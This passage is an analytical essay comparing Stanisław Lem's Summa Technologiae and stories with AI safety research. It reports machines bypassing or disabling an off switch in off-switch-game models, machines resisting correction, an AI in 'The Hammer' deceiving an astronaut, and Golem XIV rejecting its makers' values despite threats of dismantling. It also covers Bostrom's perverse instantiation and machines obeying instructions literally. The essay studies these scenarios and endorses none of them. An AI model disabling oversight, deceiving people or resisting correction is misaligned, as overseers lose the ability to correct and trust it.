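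Developers could make the machine defer to people more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But a machine that is too uncertain can't identify which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more options to choose from. A regulator of a whole economy would have an enormous number of options, so this is a problem for Lem's advisers.

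### Testing the game with Lem's objection

The single error rate hides the important difference between vetoing good plans and approving bad ones. If the board vetoes good plans at rate v and approves bad ones at rate m, asking it is worth 0.7(1 − v) − 0.3m.

With the tooth medicine, the advisers approve a bad plan because they can't tell it from a good one. If all the regulator's plans are like this and the advisers approve everything, v is 0 and m is 1, so asking is worth 0.4, the same as acting without a board. The regulator has no reason to bypass the advisers, but they provide no protection. If they veto everything instead, v is 1 and m is 0, so asking is worth 0. This is Lem's illusory regulation, though without the chaos.

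Suppose instead that the board misses 90 percent of bad plans. Asking the board is then better than acting without asking only if the board vetoes fewer than about 4 percent of good plans. A board that isn't very good at finding hidden harm therefore has to be very cautious about using its veto, which makes it even less likely to stop the harm it does suspect.

The game and Lem's story are about different problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a machine might not disable its brake. Lem's regulator already leaves the brake alone, but nobody knows when to use it. Solving the first problem is still valuable because the advisers would otherwise have no brake to use, though it doesn't make them better at judging plans.

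The constant error rate was a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the more optimistic assumption that people err less often when more is at stake. In their formula, the probability that the human allows a plan is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's worth and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β equal to 1, the human wrongly approves a plan worth −1 about 27 percent of the time, and a plan worth −10 about once in 22,000 times.

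This makes sense for many everyday decisions, since people take more care over buying a house than over buying lunch. But it assumes that people can tell how much is at stake, and in the cases that worry Lem, they can't. The advisers in his story would certainly study a proposal more carefully if they knew it could sterilize a fifth of the population, but the harm is hidden, so its size doesn't draw their attention.

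Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out a limit of their model, which assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out whether the plan was good, and only then decide whether to carry it out. A regulator connected to every statistic in the country would have many other sources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions under which the result no longer holds, along with irrational humans and overconfident machines. It adds, following earlier work by Carey, that a machine with mistaken initial beliefs about people's values or rationality may still resist correction.

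Lem's regulator and advisers also know different things, which the original game leaves out. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study such a difference with an AI that helps someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely.

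| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has, so the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall expected value is then 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected value rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the AI ignoring the off switch half of the time, even though the AI and the human want the same thing and neither reasons incorrectly.

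The obvious remedy is to let the AI and the human communicate. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the human. If the messages are limited, however, more communication can make the AI defer less. Lem therefore undervalues his own idea of a duty to publish, which removes one reason for a well-meaning machine to bypass the board. But even with full communication, the decision can only be as good as the available information allows, and neither the regulator nor the advisers has information about how the two genes interact.

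Later researchers have tried to make oversight depend less on the machine's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a machine's aims in strict order, so that no gain on its task can outweigh keeping the off switch working. That could solve the problem of the confident regulator if developers can build a machine with those priorities, but Lem's advisers would still have to decide when to press the switch.

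*The Oversight Game* (2025) starts closer to Lem's second worry and examines when people should step in if their capacity for oversight is limited. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns a penalty to both asking and overseeing, and also counts the loss when a human stops a good proposal. These models could help the advisers use their time well, but they can't identify the baldness medicine as something to investigate unless somebody already has a reason to suspect it.

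## Do Lem's stories go further than his essays?

In the *Summa*, Lem treats the fear that machines will turn on people as a myth, and the regulator he imagines stops whenever its advisers tell it to. His fiction from the same period is much less reassuring. In one story a machine turns the people of a planet into discs, in another a machine starts erasing the universe, and in a third an inventor destroys the mind he has built because it would make humanity pointless.

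| Work | First published | What people asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-fourth voyage, *The Star Diaries* | 1954 | Order, without forcing anybody | A population of discs |
| "Lymphater's Formula" | 1961 | Nothing in particular, since the inventor only wanted to show that he could build it | A mind that had no use for them |
| *The Invincible* | 1964 | Nobody knows, because the makers died long ago | A swarm that defeats a heavily armed spaceship |
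| "How the World Was Saved", *The Cyberiad* | 1965, probably 1964 in another collection | Nothing | Nothingness |

### A planet of discs

On his twenty-fourth voyage, the comic space traveler Ijon Tichy finds a planet covered with shiny discs in neat patterns. An inhabitant explains how they got there. Factory owners had bought machines that needed no workers, so the workers lost their wages and starved, while the owners couldn't sell the goods piling up in their warehouses. The planet's highest law forbade forcing anyone to do anything against their will, so the inhabitants couldn't take the factories from their owners. Instead, they built a machine to govern them and asked it to bring order without coercion. The machine built a palace, which people entered of their own accord, and it turned them into discs.

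| Option | Does it end the disorder? | Does it avoid coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | No | Yes |
| Take the factories from their owners | Yes | No |
| Turn volunteers into discs | Yes | Yes |

Of these options, only the discs pass both tests. The inhabitants had forgotten to say that they wanted to stay alive, much as Wiener's generals might forget to include their country's survival in the definition of victory. Adding that condition would not have helped much, because no option in the table would then pass. A better machine would have reported that the instructions conflicted, as Lem's regulator sometimes does in the *Summa*. The inhabitants had themselves ruled out the obvious remedy by adopting a principle they were proud of.

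The closest match in Bostrom is the machine that paralyzes people's faces into a permanent smile, one of his cases of perverse instantiation. Both machines meet the stated criteria in a way that nobody wanted. Bostrom's machine acts without permission, so someone might propose forbidding machines to do anything to people without their agreement. Lem's machine already follows that rule, and everyone still ends up as a disc. A rule about consent could still be useful, but it needs a good account of what counts as consent, since starving people who don't understand what awaits them in a palace have hardly consented.

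Tell Tale Books' catalogue entry *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* lists "Phools" as an alternate title and dates the story's first publication to 1954, in the collection *Sezam i inne opowiadania*. That is ten years before the *Summa* and sixty before *Superintelligence*.

The story does not predate Wiener's work, however. The literary scholar Alfred Gall notes that Lem summarized *Cybernetics* for the journal *Życie Nauki* while working under Choynowski after the war. Wiener's 1950 book discussed both machines that govern and machines that follow instructions literally. Lem had probably read it by 1954, and could have found most of the story's ideas there. The rule against coercion, and the way it makes the outcome worse, appear to be his own.

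### Trurl's machine makes Nothing

The heroes of *The Cyberiad* are Trurl and Klapaucius, two robots who build machines. In "How the World Was Saved", Trurl makes a machine that can create anything beginning with the letter n. Klapaucius tests it by telling it to do Nothing. It seems idle at first, but then things begin to disappear from the world. The machine explains that if it produced Nothingness all at once, nobody would be left to confirm that it had carried out the order. Klapaucius takes the order back and the machine stops.

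By then, many things are gone. The machine can destroy anything, but it can restore only things that begin with n, such as nonsense and nausea. In the story, the gaps it leaves are why the night sky is so empty.

This resembles Wiener's stories about magic more than anything in Bostrom. Klapaucius gives an order without considering what carrying it out fully would mean, and some of the damage is permanent. But Wiener's machines were dangerous partly because they could finish before anyone intervened, while Lem's machine works slowly because it wants credit, and its vanity saves the world. Bostrom warns against expecting an AI to have human traits like vanity, and a machine that cared only about producing Nothingness would have had no reason to wait.

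Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, read this story and four others from *The Cyberiad* as warnings about AI. They take three lessons from this one: technology that looks harmless can turn out to be very destructive, it may be almost impossible to stop once deployed, and engineers can't foresee what it will do because the possible interactions are endless. The first and third are reasonable readings. The second isn't, because Klapaucius only has to ask the machine to stop. He can't undo the damage, but that is a different problem and calls for different precautions.

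Krzanowski and Polak bring in Bostrom's worry about superintelligence when they discuss another story, "Trurl's Machine". Trurl builds a gigantic thinking machine that insists that two and two make seven. When he insults it, it tears itself off its foundations and chases him across the country. Krzanowski and Polak infer that a superintelligent machine might have a logic we can't understand, and they call some version of Bostrom's paperclip factory "a highly possible scenario".

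Trurl's machine is a poor match for the paperclip machine. The paperclip machine is dangerous because it is extremely good at working out how to achieve its goal, whereas Trurl's machine can't do simple addition and chases him because he hurt its feelings. If the *Summa* is right that stories of revolt mistakenly give machines human motives, "Trurl's Machine" is a clear example, and its silliness suggests that Lem knew this. The story about Nothing, or the one about the discs, would have supported the comparison much better.

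The other three stories are further from the subject. An electronic poet floods the universe with masterpieces until its owners move it to a remote corner where nobody has to listen. A king loses track of his own body after playing with a device that swaps minds. A pirate who demands information receives a device that produces far more true facts than he had imagined, so many that he can't move. Krzanowski and Polak see the first story as a defense of human art and the last as a warning about the internet. They connect the king's story with work by Sandberg and Bostrom on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain exactly in a machine.

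Krzanowski and Polak chose these stories because they thought the stories carried clear warnings, so it is to be expected that they found warnings in them. They also conclude that, according to Lem, people need a red button and someone to control it. In *The Cyberiad* this mostly works, because Trurl and Klapaucius usually notice when something has gone wrong. The *Summa* goes further than the stories on this point, because Lem gives his advisers such a button and they don't know when to press it.

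### A mind that expects to return

"Lymphater's Formula" has hardly any jokes. Lymphater, a shabby, hungry mathematician, sees a stranger buying scientific journals, follows him and asks to look through them. Over coffee, Lymphater explains that he once studied ants that seemed to know things they had neither inherited nor learned. He used the principle to build a mind that took in everything within a rapidly growing range without needing senses. It told him that evolution could not create it directly, "being herself irrational, and so she had created man", in the English translation quoted by Asymptote's *Irreconcilable Truths of Our Evolution* (2021). Lymphater destroyed it, and has worried ever since that someone else will find the formula.

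In *„Formuła Lymphatera” Stanisława Lema*, Krywak (2006) says Lymphater built the mind out of curiosity, to show that it was possible. It wasn't hostile to people. They didn't get in its way and it didn't need them, although they would have liked it to work for them. Lymphater destroyed it because he realized that humanity had served its purpose and the world would now belong to the machine. Krywak thinks destroying it only delays that outcome, since anything that someone can do, someone will do sooner or later.

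Bostrom makes a similar claim in *Superintelligence*. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He adds that people can still influence when and in what order technologies arrive, which may matter a great deal. Merton's 264 multiple discoveries also support Lymphater's fear, although someone collecting multiple discoveries won't find many that only one person made.

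Lymphater's prediction that somebody will rediscover the formula depends, like Bostrom's conjecture, on people continuing to look. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is 5 percent every year. The chance that the formula stays lost is then 46 percent after fifteen years, 8 percent after fifty and less than 1 percent after a hundred. Rediscovery is practically certain in the long run, but destroying the machine still delays it by twenty years on average, which could be very valuable if people used the time well. If the yearly chance instead starts at 5 percent but halves every year, perhaps because researchers lose interest in ants, the chance that anyone ever finds the formula is only about 10 percent.

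The machine doesn't resist. It knows Lymphater intends to destroy it and isn't worried, because it expects somebody else to build it again. This is an exception to Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence. A machine has less reason to protect itself if it doesn't care which copy of it does the work and is confident that another will be built. But it would also have to be fairly indifferent to delay, and most goals would be set back if nobody pursued them for twenty years.

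The story also comes closer to an intelligence explosion than anything in the *Summa*. The machine's knowledge grows unimaginably fast, and Lymphater wonders whether a second version of his formula could lead to a third stage of evolution, something like an artificial god. Good had given his lecture two years earlier, so Lem wasn't first. Lem doesn't explain why each stage could produce the next.

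Krywak takes the machine's account of evolution almost at face value, though the machine is not a neutral judge of whether people should build it. He describes people as tools of nature's plan and concludes that moral judgment doesn't apply to creating their successor. But he also says that evolution works blindly, by trial and error, and a blind process has no plan. Natural selection favors whatever reproduces successfully now, whether or not it leads to something more intelligent later. Even if evolution did have a goal, people would have no obvious reason to adopt it.

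In the *Summa*, Lem rejects the principle that people will build whatever they can, because he expects nobody to bother building an electronic copy of a human brain. This conflicts with the story unless Lymphater's machine would be more tempting to build than an artificial human. That is quite plausible, since the machine could do things that no person can.

### Winning without intelligence

In *The Invincible*, a spaceship of that name lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to another ship. The missing ship's crew have died, many of them after losing their memories so completely that they behaved like infants. The cause is a cloud of tiny metal automata, which are harmless individually but gather in huge numbers when threatened and use magnetic fields to erase the memories of people and machines. When the *Invincible*'s crew send out their most powerful armored vehicle,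 the cloud scrambles its electronic brain, and the crew have to destroy the vehicle themselves.

A scientist on board suggests that the automata descend from robots that another civilization left behind millions of years ago. The robots fought each other and the planet's animals, and the winners were small, simple machines that could live on sunlight and combine when necessary. The larger and cleverer ones died out. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, a blog post about the *Summa*, calls these swarms intelligent, but in the novel they are frightening because they have no intelligence.

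Some mathematics supports the idea that simple machines can win. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that if everyone in a battle can attack everyone else, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its members times the square of their number. Suppose the material in one large robot could make 10,000 small ones. The large robot would then have to be 100 million times as effective as a single small one to match them. The rule doesn't apply if only a few can attack at a time, but a cloud is well placed to surround its target.

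Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with the opposite observation, that people dominate gorillas because they are more intelligent. *The Invincible* illustrates that intelligence is only one way to win, and that its disadvantages can outweigh its benefits. Bacteria, for example, have done very well without it. The novel doesn't refute Bostrom, because the visitors are humans with limited equipment, and a superintelligence might deal with the cloud quite easily.

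Lem and Bostrom also reach a similar conclusion about machine behavior by different arguments. Bostrom expects machines with very different goals to protect themselves and secure energy. Lem's automata have no goals, but they do both because those that didn't left no descendants. Bostrom also argues from selection in *Superintelligence*, when he discusses a future with many competing machines. He worries that competition could create an enormously productive society with no one conscious in it to benefit. Regis III is a small, rather bleak version of that society, except that it produces little.

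### Can a story count as an argument?

An author can make anything happen in a story, so a story can't show that an outcome is likely. Klapaucius, for example, gets his second chance because Lem decided to give him one. But a story can refute a general claim, because that takes only one coherent counterexample. The disc story provides one to the claim that a governing machine will be safe as long as it never forces anyone, and the story's humor doesn't weaken the counterexample.

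Bostrom's examples work the same way. He invents a machine that paralyzes faces to show that a particular instruction doesn't guarantee what people want from it, and he doesn't predict that anyone will build one. The main difference is that he then states the general problem, considers how someone might repair the instruction and explains why the repair fails too. Lem usually leaves readers to work this out.

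This makes it harder to apply Skinner's test, which asks whether Lem would have accepted a later restatement as something he meant. He would probably have agreed that the disc story is about a machine that follows its instructions and ruins everyone. But in 1954, Polish censors could also have read its starving workers and unsellable goods as an attack on capitalism, and a less friendly reader could have seen a government obsessed with order. Lem may have meant all of these. The story can count as an early statement of the claim about machines, but it is weaker evidence than an essay passage would be, because readers have to supply the claim themselves.

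Krywak points out that the machine in "Lymphater's Formula" has been gone for more than ten years, so nobody can check what Lymphater, the narrator, says. Lem leaves open whether Lymphater is a tragic genius or has escaped from a mental hospital. Lymphater's claims are therefore ideas that Lem thought worth considering, but not necessarily ones he believed.

### Mocking a fear or sharing it

The fiction contradicts the *Summa* less than it first appears to. In the *Summa*, Lem denies that machines will rebel out of human-like resentment or wickedness, and none do in the four main stories. Two of the machines do what people told them to, Lymphater's has no hostility, and the automata on Regis III have no minds. "Trurl's Machine" does contain a revolt, but it is a farce. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in *Etyka robotów w Bajkach… Stanisława Lema*, traces the fear of rebellious machines back to the angels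 who turned against God. This fits Lem's view that the fear is a new form of an old myth.

Two other stories, both serious in tone, are harder to dismiss. They date from around 1959, and Asymptote discusses them in its review of *The Truth and Other Stories*, an English-language collection. In "The Hammer", an astronaut on a long voyage discovers that the ship's AI, his only companion, has been deceiving him, apparently to keep him with it. In "The Friend", a lonely man builds a strange electrical device for a friend nobody has met, who turns out to be an electronic brain that needs human hands. "The Friend" is quite close to Bostrom's concern that a confined machine might persuade people to do things for it.

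Lem seems to have written these stories while holding, in his essays, that the fear behind them was mistaken. The *Dialogues*, published in 1957, already call the fear of domination by machines a kind of fetishism, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that he believed in such dangers in the 1950s and had stopped by 1964. The AI in "The Hammer" is also attached to the astronaut in a very human way, so by the standards of the *Summa* it is an example of the myth.

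Scholars and reviewers disagree about how seriously to take Lem. Krzanowski and Polak draw practical warnings from even his most absurd stories. Krywak sees Lymphater as a tragic figure, unlike the grotesque inventors Tichy usually meets. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* calls the *Star Diaries* "black grotesque" and contrasts them with the earnest humanism of his early novels. The best thing about Lem's irony, according to Asymptote, is that readers can't be sure what he is making fun of.

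The most plausible explanation is that Lem used fiction to explore possibilities he wasn't prepared to defend. In a 1972 letter to his American translator, quoted in Lem.pl's *Votum separatum*, he said that by giving his words to a computer, "I can state things that I would not dare to say otherwise." He was writing about *Golem XIV*, a later book, so the remark doesn't prove he felt the same way about Lymphater in 1961. But Krywak sees Lymphater's machine as a forerunner of Golem. It too makes a claim about humanity's place in evolution that Lem could present without endorsing.

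## Which claims for Lem's foresight are read back into the text?

Several recent writers credit Lem with predicting the technological singularity, deep learning or the dangers people now see in AI. Most quote real passages from the *Summa*, but some quotations stop too early, and some of the best material comes from books Lem wrote a decade or more later.

### The singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of the singularity in 1993, meaning the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the work of making progress and nobody can foresee what will happen next. The *New Scientist* review on Lem's official website credits him with the singularity, as well as AI, bionics, virtual reality, nanotechnology and the theory of search engines.

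The list probably comes from Zylinska's introduction to her translation of Lem. She names AI, bionics, search engines, virtual reality, nanotechnology and the failure of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence as things he did "get right, or even managed to predict". The review uses almost the same wording and list, but drops the search for extraterrestrials and adds the singularity. Its praise is therefore probably a repetition of Zylinska's opinion rather than an independent judgment.

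In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, the science writer Prisco quotes as evidence Lem's hope that cybernetics will open "a new chapter in the Book of Technology". But that passage ends with people gaining control over their own bodies, which is nearly the opposite of machines surpassing people. Prisco also quotes Lem's warning of dangers that nobody can yet imagine, and compares it to Vinge.

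Prisco ends this quotation in the middle of a sentence. Lem goes on to say that people should not expect "a return of demons and monsters", then says he will try to outline some of the future problems anyway. Vinge thought people couldn't see past the singularity because the minds beyond it would be superior to theirs, whereas Lem says only that a new technology will bring surprises, as the railway did. Prisco does acknowledge that Lem was not a singularity enthusiast.

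The journalist Lee Billings read fragments of the *Summa* during the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where hardly anybody had heard of the book. In *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), he argues that Lem reached many of the same conclusions as believers in the singularity. As Billings reads him, Lem thought that civilization could avoid decay only by developing information farms and superhuman AI, so people must give up their agency to far more powerful minds to keep control of their fate.

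This claim conflates Lem's information farm with his discussion of machines that govern, but Lem kept the two separate. The farm has no mind to surrender to, and when he discusses governing machines, he concludes that people should keep making the decisions.

Billings also changes the reason for the crisis. In his version, human brains can no longer interpret the flood of information. Lem also writes about an avalanche of information, but he thinks science will fail to absorb it because "there will be no more prospective scientists". Billings turns a forecast about a shortage of scientists into one about information overload, which sounds much more familiar to a modern reader.

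All these claims have a more basic problem. The only prediction in the chapter that Lem refused to call fiction was that the exponential growth of science would slow down, whereas Vinge's singularity requires progress to speed up.

### Deep learning

In the April 2026 blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Tom Brown writes that Lem "anticipated the deep learning revolution". Deep learning means using large amounts of data to train artificial neural networks with many layers of simple connected units. Brown's best evidence is a passage in which Lem welcomes the perceptron, an ancestor of these networks.

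The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958. Its light sensors send signals through random connections to a set of simple units, and each active unit contributes a weight to the machine's answer. Under the standard learning rule, the machine changes these weights only when it makes a mistake.

Suppose the letter T activates units 1 and 2, and the letter L activates units 2 and 3. All the weights start at zero. The machine outputs "T" if the active weights add up to more than zero, and "L" otherwise. If it outputs "L" when the correct answer is "T", it adds 1 to each active weight. If it outputs "T" when the correct answer is "L", it subtracts 1 from each.

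| Letter shown | Sum of active weights | Answer | Weights of units 1, 2 and 3 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | L (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 |
| L | 1 | T (wrong) | 1, 0, −1 |
| T | 1 | T (right) | 1, 0, −1 |
| L | −1 | L (right) | 1, 0, −1 |

After two mistakes the machine can tell the letters apart, although nobody has told it how they differ.

Lem accurately describes such machines as having random connections and a fairly simple algorithm that controls their learning. Existing perceptrons couldn't recognize a face or read a text, but he found the prospect of better ones very promising. He was well informed and his hope was well placed, but he was reporting on a machine that already existed. In July 1958 the *New York Times* had reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious one day, a far bolder claim than any Lem makes about it.

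Lem's expectations were rather modest. Operators had to translate every task into machine language by hand, and he thought a perceptron that could read would save them a lot of time. Brown's quotation omits this, along with Lem's caution that perceptrons aren't necessarily more accurate models of the brain than ordinary digital computers. A few pages later, when Lem asks whether machines could think beyond human limits, he turns to his hypothetical "gnostic machine" rather than suggesting a bigger perceptron.

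Brown could still point to a broader resemblance. Nobody can program Lem's black box with a complete set of instructions, his economic regulator learns from its mistakes, and people get results from both without understanding them. This describes deep learning fairly well. But Turing had already said most of it in his 1950 paper, which is in Lem's bibliography. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, and said its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. He also compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Lem may well have arrived at some of these ideas by himself, but a shared source is the simpler explanation.

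Lem cites Wiener, Ashby and Turing in the *Summa*. He also mentions an American science fiction novel, Fritz Leiber's *The Silver Egghead* (1961), although he may have added that reference in a later edition. Readers can easily overlook such sources if they believe that Lem worked in isolation. The novelist Marek Oramus, for example, says in Culture.pl's *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanislaw Lem* that Lem wrote the *Summa* "basically without any contact with Western materials" and so had to come up with everything himself.

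Lem also looked for his black box mostly in the wrong places, such as colloids, living cells and chemical solutions, and he gave no procedure for training one. Rosenblatt gave one, but it trained only the last set of weights and left the connections deeper inside his machine random. Training many layers requires calculating how much each inner connection contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation, the usual method, became popular only after 1986. Lem didn't solve this problem and doesn't seem to have noticed it.

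Brown finds a forerunner of chatbots in another of Lem's thought experiments, a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers. The gramophone can't hold a conversation, because to take account of the previous question as well as the present one, it would need an answer for every pair of questions, or 10^28 recordings. A chatbot composes its answers as it goes along instead of storing them. Lem knew that the gramophone was hopeless, so he has its designer improve it until it can reason. But the designer builds in deduction and induction himself, which resembles the rule-based approach that Brown thinks Lem rejected. Lem's real question is when in this process the machine would become conscious.

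Brown begins his post with an altered quotation, in which evolution "constructs philosophers, while [design] constructs only philosophies". Where Brown has "[design]", Lem wrote "ours", meaning human language, which he was comparing with the chemical language of heredity. Lem wanted people to learn the language of heredity, a project closer to genetic engineering than to neural networks. Brown prints the original sentence further down, but many readers will remember only the opening.

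The date of the perceptron passage is also uncertain. Brown treats it as evidence from 1964, but Lem revised this chapter after the first edition. Lem shows no sign of knowing the limits of simple perceptrons that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described in a well-known 1969 book, so he probably wrote the passage before then. Rosenblatt's work on perceptrons came before the passage whichever date is right.

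### Hawking, Musk and Lem

Polak and Krzanowski (2022) make the strongest claim about AI risk. In *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, they say that Lem predicted the Internet, robotics, AI, superintelligence and synthetic poetry when the most advanced machines were calculators made of electron tubes. But several companies were selling transistor computers by 1964, and a robot arm had been working in a General Motors factory since 1961.

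In a footnote, Polak and Krzanowski add that Lem had said some sixty years earlier what Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Bill Gates were now saying about AI. In his best-known warning, from 2014, Hawking said that AI could end the human race because it might redesign itself faster and faster while people evolved too slowly to compete. In the *Summa*, Lem denies that machines will revolt, and he never says that they will design their own successors. Polak and Krzanowski rely mostly on Lem's comic stories, which can't establish that he shared Hawking's fear.

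Lem's work better supports the more modest lesson that people don't understand the technology they create and can't foresee all its consequences. His economic regulator illustrates this very well, though Wiener had already made the general point.

They end by quoting the *Summa* on the acceleration of science and technology, and remark that Lem wrote this almost sixty years ago. But Lem says in the quoted sentence that nobody needs to be an expert to notice the acceleration, so he was describing what everyone could already see in 1964.

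### *Golem XIV* and other later material

Claims that Lem foresaw AI risk often rely on *Golem XIV*, a book about a supercomputer that the Pentagon builds to plan wars. The computer becomes far more intelligent than its makers, loses interest in military strategy and lectures scientists on evolution and humanity. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the whole book in 1981.

Brown writes that Golem "refuses to be aligned". Its designers try to give it fixed values, including loyalty to the American national interest, but it says it doesn't care about American supremacy, even when they threaten to dismantle it. This is a good story about a failure to instill values, but it doesn't support fears of a takeover. Golem has no interest in power, and according to the fictional introduction, that is why humanity is safe from such machines. Brown also quotes the line that the highest intelligence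 can't be the humblest slave, a point Wiener had already made with his comparison to a clever slave.

*Golem XIV* comes closer to Good's intelligence explosion than the *Summa* does. In the lecture about itself, Golem describes a ladder of minds above the human level, each beyond the understanding of those below. Another computer, Honest Annie, is higher on it than Golem. But Lem published this lecture in 1981, sixteen years after Good's paper, so it isn't evidence of what he foresaw in 1964.

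Billings's Nautilus article ends with a speech in which Golem prophesies that people will cast off what remains of their natural humanity. Billings takes Golem to be speaking for Lem. This reading is partly fair, because the *Summa* already discusses rebuilding the human body, and Lem admitted that he spoke through Golem. But the speech is about people changing themselves, and it doesn't predict that machines will surpass them.

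The *Summa* also changed. Zylinska quotes the biophysicist Peter Butko, who calls it a work in progress because Lem corrected mistakes and updated his ideas, partly in response to readers. The first edition had a ninth chapter, on art and technology, which Lem dropped after the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski severely criticized it. A book that its author has corrected for ten years will look more prophetic than the original, though there is nothing dishonest about correcting it.

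| Later material | Date | What it adds | Did Lem claim it as a successful prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised editions of the *Summa* | 1967, 1974 | Corrections and newer references | No |
| *Golem XIV* | 1973, 1981 | A machine that rejects its makers' values, and a ladder of higher minds | No, he presented it as fiction |
| "Thirty Years Later" | 1991 | A comparison of the *Summa* with later technology | Yes, above all for virtual reality |
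| Three late collections of essays | 1996, 1999, 2000 | A review of his hits | Yes, for search engines and biological computing, among others |

### What Lem claimed for himself

In a 1992 interview that Prisco quotes, Lem called the *Summa* "a remarkably successful book" because so much of it had come true. In "Thirty Years Later", he explained that he had expected living things to become a rich source of ideas for engineers. Neural networks are a reasonable example, since the brain inspired them, however loosely.

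Lem's strongest claim in that essay is about virtual reality, which the *Summa* calls phantomatics. According to Electronic Book Review's *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, he proves convincingly that he discussed the idea long before it became fashionable. (The article dates the *Summa* to 1962, two years too early.) The literary scholar Swirski (2022), in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet*, adds that Lem later also took credit for foreseeing biological computing, autonomous search engines and the way the brain's structure adapts.

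These successes include neither the singularity nor deep learning, so Lem's admirers credit him with more than he seems to have claimed. He told the literary critic Stanisław Bereś that the *Summa* was the only one of his discursive books he was happy with, and he had good reason to point out its correct predictions.

Swirski thinks Lem was selective in his examples. In *The Megabit Bomb* (1999), Lem congratulated himself on the trions, crystals that store information in *The Magellan Nebula*. He did not mention that people in the novel invent them in the twenty-seventh century, whereas compact discs went on sale less than thirty years after the novel came out.

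Lem admitted that how fast computers developed took him completely by surprise. This matters for the claim about deep learning, because neural networks became powerful largely when researchers could train them with enormous computing power.

### The predictions nobody quotes

Swirski compares this kind of prophecy to firing a machine gun at a distant target. In 1927 the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback forecast the next twenty years and was roughly right about twelve-hour flights from New York to Paris. But he also expected doctors to eliminate cancer and engineers to transmit electric power without wires. Anyone who quotes only the flight forecast can make him look like a genius.

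A list of an author's successful predictions is weak evidence of foresight unless we also know how many he made. Suppose one author makes 200 vague claims, each with a one in ten chance of matching something later. He can expect about twenty matches and will almost certainly have at least six. Another author makes only 25 claims and also gets twenty right. An admirer who listed the best six from each would make them look equally good, although the second author's success rate was eight times as high.

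Lem's wrong predictions include his forecasts about science, on which the whole chapter on intellectronics depends. He thought there would be a million scientific journals by 2000 if growth continued. Michael Mabe, who worked in scientific publishing, counted fewer than 15,000 active refereed journals in 2001. Part of the gap exists because the two men counted different things, and Lem's starting figure of 100,000 was probably also too high.

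Lem's forecast about manpower partly came true. He expected the growth of science to slow between about 1994 and 2034 because science would run out of people. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, about 14 percent more than four years earlier. At that rate the number doubles roughly every 22 years, compared with every ten in Lem's time. But only about one person in 900 was a researcher, so the world had not run out of people. A lack of money and jobs is a more likely explanation for the slowdown. None of the three writers who praise Lem on the singularity or deep learning mentions how this forecast turned out.

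Brown credits Lem for seeing no reason to build an artificial copy of the human brain. Admirers quote that remark but not Lem's prediction, in the same chapter, that nobody is likely to build robots with quasi-human personalities either, except perhaps for the electronic brothels in Leiber's novel. Companies now give chatbots names and personalities for tutoring, customer service and companionship, though chatbots aren't robots, so it is debatable whether the prediction was wrong.

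Selective readers can also overlook good evidence. When someone complains that the *Summa* failed to predict the Internet, defenders often point to an information network in Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961). His *Dialogues* (1957) provide better evidence, which is both early and fairly specific. According to Instytut Polski, Lem already thought in that book that national, continental and eventually planetary computer networks were a realistic prospect. The institute adds on the same page that Lem's most famous remark about the Internet, on how many idiots it had revealed to him, is apocryphal.

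### Is this too strict?

Lem's defenders can reply that the *Summa* shouldn't be judged as a list of specific predictions. Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, argues that Lem described broad tendencies and didn't try to guess which tools people would have. Lem says a caveman would expect the technology of the future to be huge, magnificently hewn stones, and a forecaster who concentrates on particular devices makes the same mistake.

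Swirski's standard seems too strict. He wants precise predictions with deadlines, and he argues that Lem can't have predicted cloning because Lem never mentioned Crestview Genetics, an Argentine company that clones polo horses. But an author could deserve credit for foreseeing cloned animals without knowing the company's name. Swirski makes a better argument in the same passage, that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* had already described growing identical people from one egg.

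A broad prediction still has to rule something out, and almost nothing could have refuted the claim that machines would become more capable. Lem's suggestion that the most useful machines might be ones nobody understands was riskier. Many AI researchers of the time hoped to build intelligence out of explicit rules, and if they had succeeded, people could have read the machine's reasoning. Lem favored the less popular approach, which later did better, and he deserves some credit for this even though Turing had the idea first. Even judged broadly, the claim that he foresaw the singularity fails, because he expected science to slow down rather than accelerate.

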